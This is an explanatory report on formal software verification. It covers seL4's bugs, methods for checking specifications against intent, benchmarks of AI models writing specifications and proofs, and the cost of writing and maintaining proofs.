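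Two fixes in the project's release notes are consistent with this claim. seL4 comes in many configurations for different processors and features, and the proofs cover only some of them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a crash in an unverified configuration for virtual machines on multicore Arm processors. Its *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) fixed a critical crash bug, present since version 4.0.0, in an unverified virtualisation feature for x86 processors.

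The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a critical bug on 32-bit Arm processors that affected verified configurations in all previous versions. A program with enough rights could keep a capability for a page of memory after the page was unmapped from the program's address space. If the program then requested cache maintenance on that page, the kernel did not check whether the page was still mapped. The processor raised a fault while running kernel code, and the whole system crashed.

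The Foundation explains that the proof assumes correct cache maintenance, and Klein and colleagues had already listed cache management among their assumptions in 2009. The claim about verified code therefore holds, but only on a strict reading, because the kernel lacked a check and most users would call that a kernel bug. The word "small" in the project's account does not fit a defect that the Foundation itself rates as critical. The practical risk was lower in systems built with Microkit or CAmkES, the project's own frameworks, because these do not give components the capabilities that the attack requires.

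The same release fixed a second fault in verified Arm configurations. When the kernel switched between certain threads, it did not properly save and restore one processor register, so one thread could overwrite a value that another was about to read. Here too, the proof had assumed the switching code was correct. The worst bug in the release was in an unverified configuration for x86 processors, where a malicious virtual machine and a cooperating program outside it could run their own code with the kernel's full privileges.

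Extending the proofs exposed some of these bugs, which testing and use had missed. Two researchers working on integrity for 64-bit Arm processors independently discovered that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual machine's timer, a bug fixed in version 14.0.0. Work on new correctness proofs for a variant of the kernel with a different scheduler revealed several of the faults fixed in version 16.0.0.

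Others were found in an audit of code that belongs to verified configurations but that the proofs do not cover. The next release, version 17.0.0, followed that audit. On the project's home page, *The world's most highly assured and fastest operating system kernel*, the seL4 Foundation thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. The cache bug had been in every earlier version of a kernel deployed for more than a decade, so a long period without reported failures is poor evidence that a proof's assumptions are true.

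## Checking a specification against what people meant

No program can certify that a specification matches an intent that nobody has written down. Suppose two people each ask an AI system for a function that "returns the position of k in a sorted list", and both receive the same specification, which permits any position where k occurs. If k occurs several times, one of them wants the first position and the other would accept any. A certifying program would receive the same request and specification in both cases, so it would have to return the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. More computing power would not help, because only the users can supply the missing information.

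Engineers can still look for signs that a specification is wrong, but they have little established theory to guide them. *Specification Engineering*, the report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues on a September 2025 research seminar, notes that little is understood about what makes a specification correct or how to validate one against a user's intent.

### Partial checks on a search function

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the problem with a function that receives a sorted list a and a number k. It should return the first position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is not in the list. For [10,20,20,20,30] and k = 20, the correct result is 1. The list has n elements, and n is at least 1. Suppose a first draft has the precondition

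a[i] ≤ a[j] for all positions i < j

and this postcondition for the result r:

if r = −1, no element equals k; otherwise r is a position in the list and a[r] = k.

The easiest check is to run the draft specification on cases whose answers are known. The draft accepts the correct result, 1, but it also accepts the incorrect result 3, so it is too weak. A team that tried only correct results would have missed this.

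The team can also try to prove something that should follow from the specification. Here each input should have only one acceptable result, so if r and r′ are both acceptable for the same input, they should be equal. The proof fails for the draft, with r = 1 and r′ = 3 as a counterexample. It succeeds once the postcondition also says that no element before position r equals k. The seL4 and AWS teams did the same on a larger scale when they derived security properties from their detailed specifications. Such checks can be a large part of the work. In the seminar report, Pamela Zave of Princeton University says that 62% of the code in her formal model of network architecture serves only for validation. The method finds only faults that contradict a consequence somebody has thought of.

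Preconditions need a check of their own. Suppose the author forgets the condition i < j and writes

a[i] < a[j] for all positions i and j.

When i and j are the same position, the precondition requires a[i] < a[i], which is false, so no list with at least one element satisfies it. The specification applies only to permitted inputs, and there are none, so every program satisfies it, including one that always returns 7 and one that crashes immediately. Such a specification is vacuous. The team detects this by using a solver to search for an input that meets the precondition, and the solver finds that none exists. Proving consequences of the specification would not have exposed the problem, because anything follows from a contradiction and every proof would have succeeded. Testing the postcondition alone would not have helped either, because the postcondition is correct.

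Finding one input that a precondition permits is only a minimal check. The precondition "a[i] < a[j] for all positions i < j" permits [10,20,30] but is too strict, because it excludes every list with repeated elements. A precondition that omits the order is too loose and permits [3,2,3]. A binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the list still to be searched, can fail to find the 2 in that list, so nobody could prove it correct. Trying the precondition on known valid and invalid inputs reveals both faults.

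A postcondition can also be almost vacuous. Suppose the author writes "there is a position i such that if a[i] = k, then r = i" instead of "there is a position i such that a[i] = k and r = i". If the list contains any element other than k, that element's position makes the statement true, whatever r is. The check on the precondition doesn't catch this mistake, but testing the postcondition on a single wrong result does, because the postcondition accepts it.

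A team that already has a program can alter it and try to verify the altered version. Searching from the right instead of the left changes the example's result from 1 to 3, but the program still satisfies the first draft. Fonseca and colleagues applied this check to IronFleet by disabling its handling of repeated requests. With the vacuous precondition, every alteration passes. A failed proof is harder to interpret because the tool may only need a hint, so the team should look for a concrete input on which the altered program breaks the specification. Lahiri describes a variant that requires no program, which changes the outputs in known correct cases and counts how many of the changed outputs the specification rejects. He adds that the changes should resemble mistakes that people and AI systems actually make.

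A second person can also write a specification from the same request without seeing the first. That person might write, "Let c be the number of elements smaller than k. If c < n and a[c] = k, the result is c; otherwise it is −1." In a sorted list the smaller elements come first, so c is the first position of k whenever k occurs. An attempt to prove this specification equivalent to the first draft fails, again because of the result 3, but the proof succeeds for the repaired draft. A second version of libcrux's decompression formula, written directly from the published standard, would have exposed the wrong constant in the same way. But two authors can make the same mistake. If the user counts positions from 1, both specifications are wrong and the equivalence proof still succeeds.

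Finally, the team can look for an input on which two readings of the request give different results, and ask the user about it. For example, they could ask, "If the list is [10,20,20,20,30] and you are looking for 20, is 3 an acceptable answer?" The user can answer without knowing any logic, and the reply shows whether the function must return the first position. This works only if somebody has thought of both readings and the user has a settled view, and people often have no settled view on questions such as what counts as an insulting comment.

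### Acceptance and rejection rates

Two numbers summarise how a specification does on known cases:

acceptance rate = correct outputs accepted / correct outputs tested

rejection rate = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tested

For the list [10,20,20,20,30], testing every result from −1 to 4 with k = 20 and with k = 24, which is not in the list, gives twelve cases. Two are correct: 1 for k = 20 and −1 for k = 24. The first draft accepts both, so its acceptance rate is 100%. It rejects all of the ten wrong outputs except 2 and 3 for k = 20, so its rejection rate is 80%. A postcondition that is always true scores 100% and 0%, and one that is always false scores 0% and 100%, so neither rate is informative without the other. The same two rates can be calculated for preconditions, using valid and invalid inputs. This report does not call the rates "soundness" and "completeness" because Agarwal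 and colleagues use those terms in the opposite sense to Lahiri.

A specification can pass every test in a finite suite and still not match what people meant. For example, adding "or n > 100" to the repaired postcondition makes it permit any result for lists with more than 100 elements, and no test with a shorter list can reveal this. Random tests can also miss rare faults by chance. A specification that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes a hundred random tests about 90% of the time.

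### Verus-SpecBench

Autoformalization makes these checks more urgent, because a machine can write specifications faster than people can examine them. Agarwal and colleagues released Verus-SpecBench in May 2026 to measure how well AI models write specifications. The benchmark has 581 tasks from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. In each task, a model receives a problem in English and must write a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. It also gets documentation, a worked example and three sample tests, and it can run the verifier while it works. The limit for each problem is 75 minutes and $2.50.

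The hidden tests for an average problem consist of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones. Many come from "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs. When a hack succeeded, the broken program's output became one of the wrong outputs that the specification has to reject. These outputs come from mistakes that programmers actually made, which Lahiri recommends using.

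Verus specifications are logical statements and normally cannot be run. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a given test. If the result is inconclusive, the evaluator translates the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it. For this translation, the researchers extended a Verus feature to handle sets, maps and statements about several variables within fixed ranges. A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test.

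| Model | Passed all tests | Passed the tests with valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Testing with invalid inputs and wrong outputs greatly lowers the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which would look almost as good as Gemini without those tests. The last three models scored low partly because many of their specifications did not compile. Results also vary between attempts. In three runs, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 75.6% of the problems at least once but only 34.8% every time.

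Agarwal and colleagues found three main kinds of error:

- Some postconditions accept wrong outputs. One problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs with no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex required only that the two numbers in a pair are not both even, so its specification accepts 3 and 6.
- Some preconditions omit a promise in the problem. Another task gives n rectangles, promises that at least n − 1 of them share a point, and asks for such a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left out the promise. Their preconditions therefore permit three rectangles that don't touch, for which no correct answer exists.
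- Some postconditions reject correct outputs. To count the grid points covered by a set of circles, Gemini wrote a complicated specification that rejected correct counts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded by counting the points column by column.

In another case, GPT-5.3-Codex had to write a specification for choosing four sticks that form the best rectangle by a given measure. It defined how to compare rectangles by that measure but never used the definition, so the specification accepted any rectangle.

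The models may have understood the problems even when their specifications were wrong. The researchers took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked it for a Python program instead, and it solved 153 of them. They also asked the model to judge its own specifications, and it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test. An AI review is therefore a useful addition to running the test cases, but a poor replacement for it.

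Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the scores fall quickly over the first few dozen tests of each kind and then level off. This suggests that more tests of the same kind would find little, but faults unlike any of the tests could still go undetected, and they describe their measure as an approximation. In the pairs problem, for example, the faulty specification would have passed a test set whose wrong pairs all consisted of even numbers. Contest problems are also unusually favourable material because they are short and self-contained and already state the permitted inputs, while most requests for software are less complete.

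### AuXSpec

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later reported results for Lean and for newer models. The method pairs every postcondition with a second version that a computer can run. One problem is to decide whether a list contains two or more neighbouring elements whose sum is a multiple of k. For [23,2,4,6,7] and k = 6 the answer is yes, because 2 + 4 = 6. The natural postcondition is that there are a start, an end and a whole number m such that the sum equals m × k. A computer cannot try every m, so the runnable version tries every start and end and tests whether k divides the sum. Once the two versions are proved to agree on all valid inputs, a test of the runnable version is also a test of the natural one.

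The researchers used this method to build a dataset of 3,037 problems from LeetCode, a programming-practice website, and set 300 aside for evaluation. A model's specification passes if it compiles, gives the right answer on fixed tests and satisfies several AI judges. They also trained two models of their own, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and rewarded them for writing specifications that passed these checks. For comparison, they used Verina, a separate set of 189 problems with reference specifications. The table shows how often the first attempt succeeded.

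| Model | AuXSpec test set | Verina, no tests in the prompt | Verina, tests in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuXSpec 27B | 65.7% | 84.5% | 91.9% |
| AuXSpec 9B | 58.6% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.7% | 77.8% | 86.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 43.8% | 69.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.8% | 42.1% | 85.1% |

The first column favours AuXSpec's own models, which were trained on the same file format and rewarded by the same judges. Verina is a fairer comparison, and the larger model still leads on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score doubles when the prompt includes test cases, so examples can help even when there is already an English description. The scores cannot be compared directly with those on Verus-SpecBench because the problems, the language and the passing criteria all differ.

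Two of the researchers examined 100 specifications from the trained models that had passed all the automatic checks, and found 90 correct. The other ten all had errors in their preconditions. Three, for example, omitted a guarantee that the answer fits into 32 bits, and another omitted the required format of a time. These errors make a specification too strong, so a program proved against it still works on the inputs the user cares about, but a correct program may be impossible to verify.

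The 300 reference problems allow a rare comparison of proof with human review. Fourteen of them contained specification errors, all of which had passed the tests and the AI judges. Human review alone found nine, proof attempts alone found two, and both methods found the other three. In the nine cases, the theorem that the two versions agree already had a valid proof, because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. In AuXSpec the runnable version is written to match the other version, so it inherits that version's errors. Someone working only from the English text might have avoided the misunderstanding.

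### From tests to full specifications

Lahiri argues that users can formalize their intent partly or completely, and he proposes four levels of this "intent formalization". For the search function, the first would be a test, such as checking that the result for [10,20,20,20,30] and 20 is 1. The second is a contract that the program checks while it runs, for instance that every result other than −1 is a position containing k. The third is a logical contract like the repaired postcondition, which a verifier can prove for all inputs. The fourth is a specialised language in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate the program from it. 3DGen, a system that works at this fourth level, uses AI agents to translate English descriptions of network formats into such a language, and has produced verified parsers for 20 formats.

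The lower levels can be useful without a proof. Lahiri reports that AI-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. Some of these bugs had been missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers such conditions from program runs.

TiCoder, which Lahiri helped develop, automates asking the user. It has a language model write several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a particular output is right. Suppose the request is "Find the shared elements from two lists." TiCoder might ask whether [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. For the search function, it could compare an ordinary binary search, which looks in the middle first and returns 2, with a program that scans from the left and returns 1.

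In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% when they used TiCoder, and they found the work less mentally demanding. But the study was small and used benchmark problems. Because the developers were judging code, it is also only indirect evidence about approving logical contracts. TiCoder's questions cover only differences between its candidates, so if every candidate returns the first position, no question will reveal that the user wanted the last. Lahiri adds that generating enough different candidates becomes computationally demanding for large pieces of code.

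### Trusting the translator

A user who cannot read formal logic trusts the AI system that writes the specification instead of the one that writes the program, so formal verification might seem to offer them nothing.

The objection is correct if the user sees only an English summary by the same system. "Returns the position of k" describes both the faulty draft and the repaired postcondition, and a system that missed the difference once may miss it again. Concrete cases can be checked without the translator. If the user says that 3 is a wrong answer, a verifier can establish whether the specification permits 3, so for that case the user has to trust only the verifier and his or her own judgement. For cases nobody has asked about, the user still depends on the translator, though less so if a second, independently written specification agrees with the first.

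The objection also overestimates how much being able to read the formal text helps. Chechik and colleagues report that Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin gave 181 participants logical formulas of the kind used in specifications and found that negations and additional operators made them harder to understand. A reviewer with experience in Lean missed one of the errors in AuXSpec's reference problems. The formula was meant to say that for every position i below n, A holds exactly when B does. Lean groups the symbols differently, so the formula instead said that B holds exactly when "i < n implies A" does. If i is n or more, that implication is automatically true, so B would have to hold for those positions as well. As a result, the specification rejected every output, although it looked correct. Wang, Yuan and colleagues discovered this only when they tried to prove the theorem about the two versions.

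Showing people cases also has limits. Alcino Cunha, who teaches a specification language called Alloy, told the seminar that students sometimes seemed to struggle with the counterexamples the tool drew for them. Users are more likely to answer reliably about a familiar situation, such as which of two equally urgent patients a clinic should see first, than about a list of numbers. The approach also becomes less practical as the number of rules grows. A few well-chosen cases cover most of what can go wrong with a search function, but no user could judge enough cases for a payroll with 3,000 rates. Somebody who understands both the wage agreement and the formal text would have to compare the two rule by rule.

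## What proofs cost to write and maintain, by hand and with AI

The seL4 team spent about seven person-months on its two formal specifications and about eleven person-years on proving that the kernel meets them. Klein (2014) and his co-authors published a breakdown, based partly on weekly records and partly on conservative estimates:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
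| Abstract specification | 0.3 |
| Translating the prototype into a second, executable specification | 0.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries that other projects can reuse | 9 |
| Proof that the prototype refines the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code refines the prototype | 3 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof about the machine code | 2 |

Designing the code for proof seems to have taken no extra effort. A formula based on line counts predicts 4 person-years for a kernel of this size without proof, and a group in Karlsruhe spent about 6 on Pistachio, a comparable unverified kernel. Klein and his co-authors recommend that even teams planning no proof write a Haskell prototype first.

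The specification took more work than its entry in the table suggests. While working on the first refinement proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of them corrected mistakes in the design or its algorithms, and the others made the proof easier.

Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement proof, and matching the steps of the two descriptions took the other 20%. The second proof took much less effort because the team could reuse those invariants and did not have to prove any about the C code.

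The table has no entry for review by outsiders. Klein, in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, argues that a certifier who trusts the proof checker needs to examine only the specification with its properties and the model of the C language. Review then takes more work as the specification grows, but not as the proof does. This saves a lot of work, although seL4's specification still has almost 5,000 lines.

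### What the well-known figures include

Before AI systems could write proofs, people usually summed up the effort behind seL4 as 25 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Klein's 25 person-years cover the whole project, including exploratory work and models that the team later discarded, and he attributes about twelve of them to the kernel's own proof. The Trustworthy Systems group's website uses the same number for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. Toby Murray, who co-wrote a 2014 paper on seL4, advised a mailing list to use that paper's numbers instead, which total 22.7 person-years for the kernel and its correctness proof, or 28.8 with the proofs about security and machine code.

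People wrote 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof and tools generated the rest, according to *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a blog post that defends the seL4 figures against misuse. The proof covers about 7,500 lines of C, excluding the start-up code, so there are about 22 handwritten lines of proof for each verified line.

The prices per line differ mainly in what they include:

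| Dollars per line | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| 700 | All 25 person-years |
| Under 350 | The twelve person-years for the kernel's own proof |
| 362 | The 22.7 person-years for the kernel, specifications, tools and correctness proof |
| 78 | The security proofs |
| 127 | An estimate for building and proving a new kernel with the existing tools, at 8 person-years |
| 1,000 | A rule of thumb for designing, building and certifying a conventional high-assurance system |

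The $700 and $362 figures cover similar amounts of work, so most of the difference must come from the assumed cost of a person-year or from which lines were counted.

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, give the often-quoted range of $200 to $400. Their starting figures are $362 for correctness and $78 for security, which add up to $440, more than the top of the range. The lower end reflects their estimate that a team could repeat the work at half the cost. Three of the six worked for General Dynamics, which was planning products based on seL4, and the other three belonged to the research organisation that had verified it.

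The rule of thumb of $1,000 per line refers to level 6 of 7 in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security. At that price, seL4's 8,700 lines would have cost $8.7 million instead of about $3.1 million. *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) reports a similar figure from Green Hills, which makes a rival high-assurance kernel, and notes that it includes validation, evaluation and certification. The seL4 figures leave out certification, and Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair. seL4 may well have been cheaper than a conventional high-assurance kernel, but we can't conclude from these figures that it cost only a third as much.

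Klein and colleagues estimate that verification costs about five times as much as good conventional engineering for embedded systems.

### Code size and the complexity of the property

The same group studied its records to see whether a project leader could predict how much work a proof would take. The researchers compared the lengths of the specification and the C code for each kernel call and found a nearly linear relation (the correlation between the executable specification and the C code was 0.95), so functional specifications grow roughly in proportion to the code. A standard industrial measure of software size, calculated from the user manual, was a poor predictor.

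They then compared the length of a proof with the time people had spent on it, and again found a straight line. It accounted for 91% of the variation among the parts of the project. The third study compared each lemma's statement with its proof. They measured the size S of a statement by counting the definitions it depends on, and found that the number of lines L in the proof grows with the square of S. If E is the effort, the fitted relations are

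L ≈ a·S² and E ≈ b·L, and therefore E ≈ a·b·S².

Doubling the size of the statement would then quadruple the effort, probably because every operation has to preserve every invariant. Ten operations and ten invariants require 100 small proofs, while twenty of each require 400.

The square relation helps explain why large proofs take so much effort, but it can't yet reliably predict the effort for a particular project. The constant a varied widely between projects. The fit was also much weaker until the researchers removed from each statement the definitions its proof never used, and nobody knows for certain which those will be before the proof is written. When other researchers repeated the analysis on about 200 Isabelle projects, the relation held well in only about 50, though software verification projects were especially common among the best fits. The last formula also combines two different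 measurements, the size of a lemma and the size of a whole specification.

A stronger property can take more work to prove even if the code stays the same. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* gives the example of sorting, where proving that the output is also a permutation of the input takes much more work than proving that it is ordered. Similarly, proving integrity for the seL4 kernel took 7.4 person-months, while proving confidentiality for the same kernel took 40.7. Nearly half of the confidentiality work went into removing the choices that the abstract specification left open and that refinement could turn into leaks.

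The post therefore objects to comparing projects by lines of proof per line of code, and lists the sizes of several verified systems, in thousands of lines:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS, a kernel | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM, a hypervisor | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad, a set of secure applications | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

People proved the first three with interactive proof assistants. Ironclad's developers used Dafny, whose solver does much of the proving automatically, so they wrote far less proof text relative to the length of their specification. But CertiKOS has a slightly shorter specification than SeKVM and four times as much proof, so specification length is also a poor predictor of proof length.

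If the cost really grows with the square of the specification, splitting a system into k equal and independent modules reduces it from S² to

k·(S/k)² = S²/k.

In theory, splitting a program into ten modules would cut the effort of proving it to a tenth. In practice, the saving is smaller because the modules' specifications are longer in total than the original one, and someone also has to prove that the modules work together. According to the post, seL4 probably couldn't benefit because its parts are too tightly connected.

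File systems are easier to divide. The seL4 group wrote two of them in Cogent, a language designed for proof. Its compiler translates a program into C and generates a formal description of the program, with a proof that the C code matches it. People then only have to prove that the description meets the specification. Verifying two functions, with 500 lines of Cogent in total, took the equivalent of 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Two functions are a small sample, and the Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as handwritten ones.

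### The cost of a change

Verified code needs new proof work whenever it changes. Klein and his co-authors recorded what several changes to seL4 cost:

| Change | Writing the code | Updating the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day | 2 to 3 days |
| New call that combines existing calls | One day | Under a quarter of a person-month |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
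| Single-use reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last change affected less than 5% of the code but required 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants on which much of the proof relied. It introduced reply capabilities, which let the receiver of a message answer it once. The kernel creates a reply capability while delivering the message and deletes it after use. Before this change, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, so the team had to prove that those conditions held along many new paths and revise some kernel-wide invariants.

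Some of this work saves effort elsewhere. In one case, the seL4 team used an invariant to show that most of a planned optimisation was unnecessary, and cut a change of about 20 lines to one. The team also no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code. But the proofs grew to more than 600,000 lines as the team added properties, features and processors, and a code change can affect any part of them that depends on the altered code.

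### How a language model writes a proof

A language model writes proofs by trial and error. It reads the theorem and the code, proposes a proof or part of one, runs the checker, reads the error messages and tries again. In Lean, it writes tactics and intermediate lemmas. In Dafny or Verus, it adds annotations such as loop invariants until the solver accepts the code. Wrong guesses take time and money, but the checker rejects them.

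Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, describe a typical case. They work for Asymptotic, a firm that verifies code for customers, and their tool, Rust-Prover, translates a Rust program and its specification into Lean. One task is a function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result does not fit. It keeps the remaining digits in a variable cur and the reversed ones in res. For the input 123, the loop goes through these values:

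| cur | res |
|---|---|
| 123 | 0 |
| 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 321 |

The specification defines a recursive function h(cur, res) that returns res when cur is 0 and otherwise moves one digit across and calls itself again. If R is the expected result, the invariant that the model found is

cur ≥ 0, res ≥ 0 and h(cur, res) = R.

The invariant holds in the first row because the specification defines R as h(123, 0). Each round preserves it because h moves digits the same way the loop does. When cur reaches 0, h returns res, so res must be R. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote about 150 lines of Lean in about two minutes and used three official checks. It had not seen the benchmark's own Verus proof, which uses nearly the same invariant.

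Longer proofs can exceed the amount of text a model can use at once, so EasyProver divides the work among many copies of one model. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built mainly at AWS. An agent can start others to try different strategies or prove intermediate lemmas. Each new agent begins with an empty history and returns only what it found, so the first agent does not have to read all the failed attempts. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. EasyProver also tries many tactics at the same time and returns only one that works. In one example, the attempts produced about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of output, while the successful tactic had about 30.

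### Proving code that already exists

The easiest task to measure is proving that a given program meets a given specification. The researchers who published Verina reported in 2025 that the best model proved 4.9% of its 189 tasks on the first attempt. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver had resolved all 189, meaning that it had either proved each statement or proved that it was false. These and other results from 2026 include the following:

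| Tasks | Result | Limits and cost |
|---|---|---|
| VeriContest, translated into Lean: 1,007 contest programs with 1,325 theorems | All proved | 40 checks and 3 hours per theorem; $1,792 in total |
| VeriContest, in Verus: the 50 programs with the longest known proofs | 49 proved | 10 attempts and 3 hours per program; median $0.92 per proof |
| Verina: 189 small functions | All resolved | One run |
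| NTP4VC: 600 proof obligations from industrial code | 597 resolved | One run |
| AEGIS: 2,000 statements about Rust programs translated into Lean | 1,054 proved | 30 minutes per statement |

The VeriContest run is particularly informative because it has a measured total. Three agents working in parallel finished in about 35 hours. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and no proof needed more than seven of the 40 permitted checks. In a second run, a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, tried every theorem first, and Opus 5.5 took over when Luna failed. Together they again proved every theorem. The recorded cost was $643, but the records for some sessions are missing.

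The $1,792 total covers finding the proofs, but not building Rust-Prover or writing the original specifications, which experts had already reviewed. A program and AI agents then had to restate those specifications for the tool. The researchers ran 658 of the 1,007 restated specifications against the benchmark's tests. An agent reviewed the rest, some only by sample, and found no errors.

Better models seem to explain much of the progress. Serbanuta and colleagues gave ten of the theorems to nine models. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort for about half a dollar each. Ganguly and colleagues did not test their model without EasyProver, so their results do not show how much the elaborate search adds.

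EasyProver's result on AEGIS is harder to reconcile with the others. It proved only 52.7% of the statements, although AEGIS, like VeriContest, consists of contest problems with Rust solutions that a tool has translated into Lean. The time limit is unlikely to be the main reason, because nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. The programs and models also differ, but the origin of the statements may matter more. Every VeriContest program already had a proof, so its specification was certainly provable and was probably stated in a convenient way. An AI agent wrote the AEGIS specifications, and nobody knew in advance which of them were provable, so some of the 943 unresolved statements may be false. Someone who verifies new code also does not know in advance whether its specification is provable, so AEGIS may be the better guide to such work.

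The perfect scores need other qualifications. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been public since May 2026, so Opus 5.5 may have seen them before the test in Verus. No Lean versions existed, although a model could have remembered an invariant from the Verus proof. Ganguly and colleagues report 79% on CLEVER, another Lean benchmark, but they counted only the 143 tasks that worked with their version of Lean. Their 113 successes would be 70% of the full set of 161.

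### Writing code and proof together

A system that writes both the program and the proof can choose code that is easy to prove, but it also has to make the proof fit the program. The VeriContest benchmark's own evaluation gave each model one attempt, without feedback from the checker. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92% of the problems and a correct specification for 48%. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid proof for 14%. Given only the English description, it had to write all three and succeeded on 5%.

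Feedback helps here too. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes agents that write ordinary code with loops and variables and prove it correct in Lean. Combining different kinds of proof raised their success rate on Verina from 15% to 55% at small budgets, measured as the number of agents times the number of turns each could take. The system also proved the correctness of an implementation of heapsort, a fast sorting algorithm.

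When agents choose the code as well as prove it, their success rate may include programs too slow to use, such as a sorting function that tries every permutation. *P³* (2026), which tests agents that plan the program and the proof together, points out that Verina and AlgoVeri, a set of 77 classical algorithms, set no limits on running time. Agents can therefore pass with programs whose running time grows exponentially.

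### From functions to repositories

Most of these benchmarks consist of isolated functions. A proof in a real project may depend on definitions and lemmas in many files, and the agent has to find the ones it needs. VeriSoftBench takes its 500 tasks from existing repositories. According to *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), general-purpose coding agents solved between 93 and 100 tasks in a subset of 100. Adding Lean-specific tools to one configuration reduced its cost from $44.84 to $33.17 and helped it solve three more tasks. The researchers did not test the other 400 tasks, which may be harder.

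Proving a theorem in an existing repository is a much smaller job than verifying the whole repository, because somebody has already chosen the definitions and stated the theorem, and usually knows that it is true. In a new project, the agents also have to work out which invariants the system needs and revise them when one fails. Writing the library lean-zip, which took AI agents hundreds of sessions, was closer to this kind of work.

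Nobody can estimate the cost of verifying a kernel by multiplying the VeriContest price of about $1.35 per proof. The contest programs are independent of one another, so proving twice as many costs about twice as much. In seL4, a new invariant has to hold for every operation, and an invariant that turns out to be false can invalidate work across the whole proof.

### Repairing an old proof

Proofs can also stop working when nobody has changed the code. A solver finds proofs by rules of thumb, so a new version may not find one that an older version found. Ochem (2026), chief product officer of AdaCore, which sells the tools for SPARK, describes such a case in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*. Seven years earlier, he had proved that a set of operations for copying data in memory was correct, but the same code no longer passed the current prover.

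Ochem knew how to repair it. He would run the prover, look at the failed checks, allow more time and add assertions where the solver needed them. He estimated this would take several days of concentrated work, and he had put it off for years because he already knew the code was correct.

In 2026, he gave an AI agent the code and his article about the original proof. After a short discussion of strategy, the agent worked for about an hour and repaired everything. He then asked it to make the proof easier for the solver. The agent lowered the prover's effort setting from level 4 to level 2 and the time limit from 600 to 120 seconds. The prover accounted for most of the running time.

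The repair is a good example of maintenance that people put off because it is tedious, and Ochem links to the resulting code changes so others can check them. But his figure of several days is an estimate of work he never did. The conditions were also unusually good, because the specification already existed, the code was correct, and its assertions recorded most of the reasoning. Adding reply capabilities to seL4 was different because the team had to find new invariants after the old ones had become false. AdaCore makes the prover, so it also benefits if customers believe that proofs now take little work to maintain.

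### Will verification become mainstream?

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann forecast that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that for most systems, a proof now costs more than the bugs it would remove. His example of the expense is seL4, where each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work. If AI makes proofs much cheaper, they would be worth writing for many more programs. Developers would also have more reason to want proofs, because a proof would let them accept AI-generated code without reading it.

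The prediction about cost has come true for short programs with finished specifications. Ten months after the prediction, proving 1,007 such programs cost less than $2,000. Kleppmann's figure of half a person-day overstates the work needed to repeat a proof by hand, because it includes the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on reusable tools.

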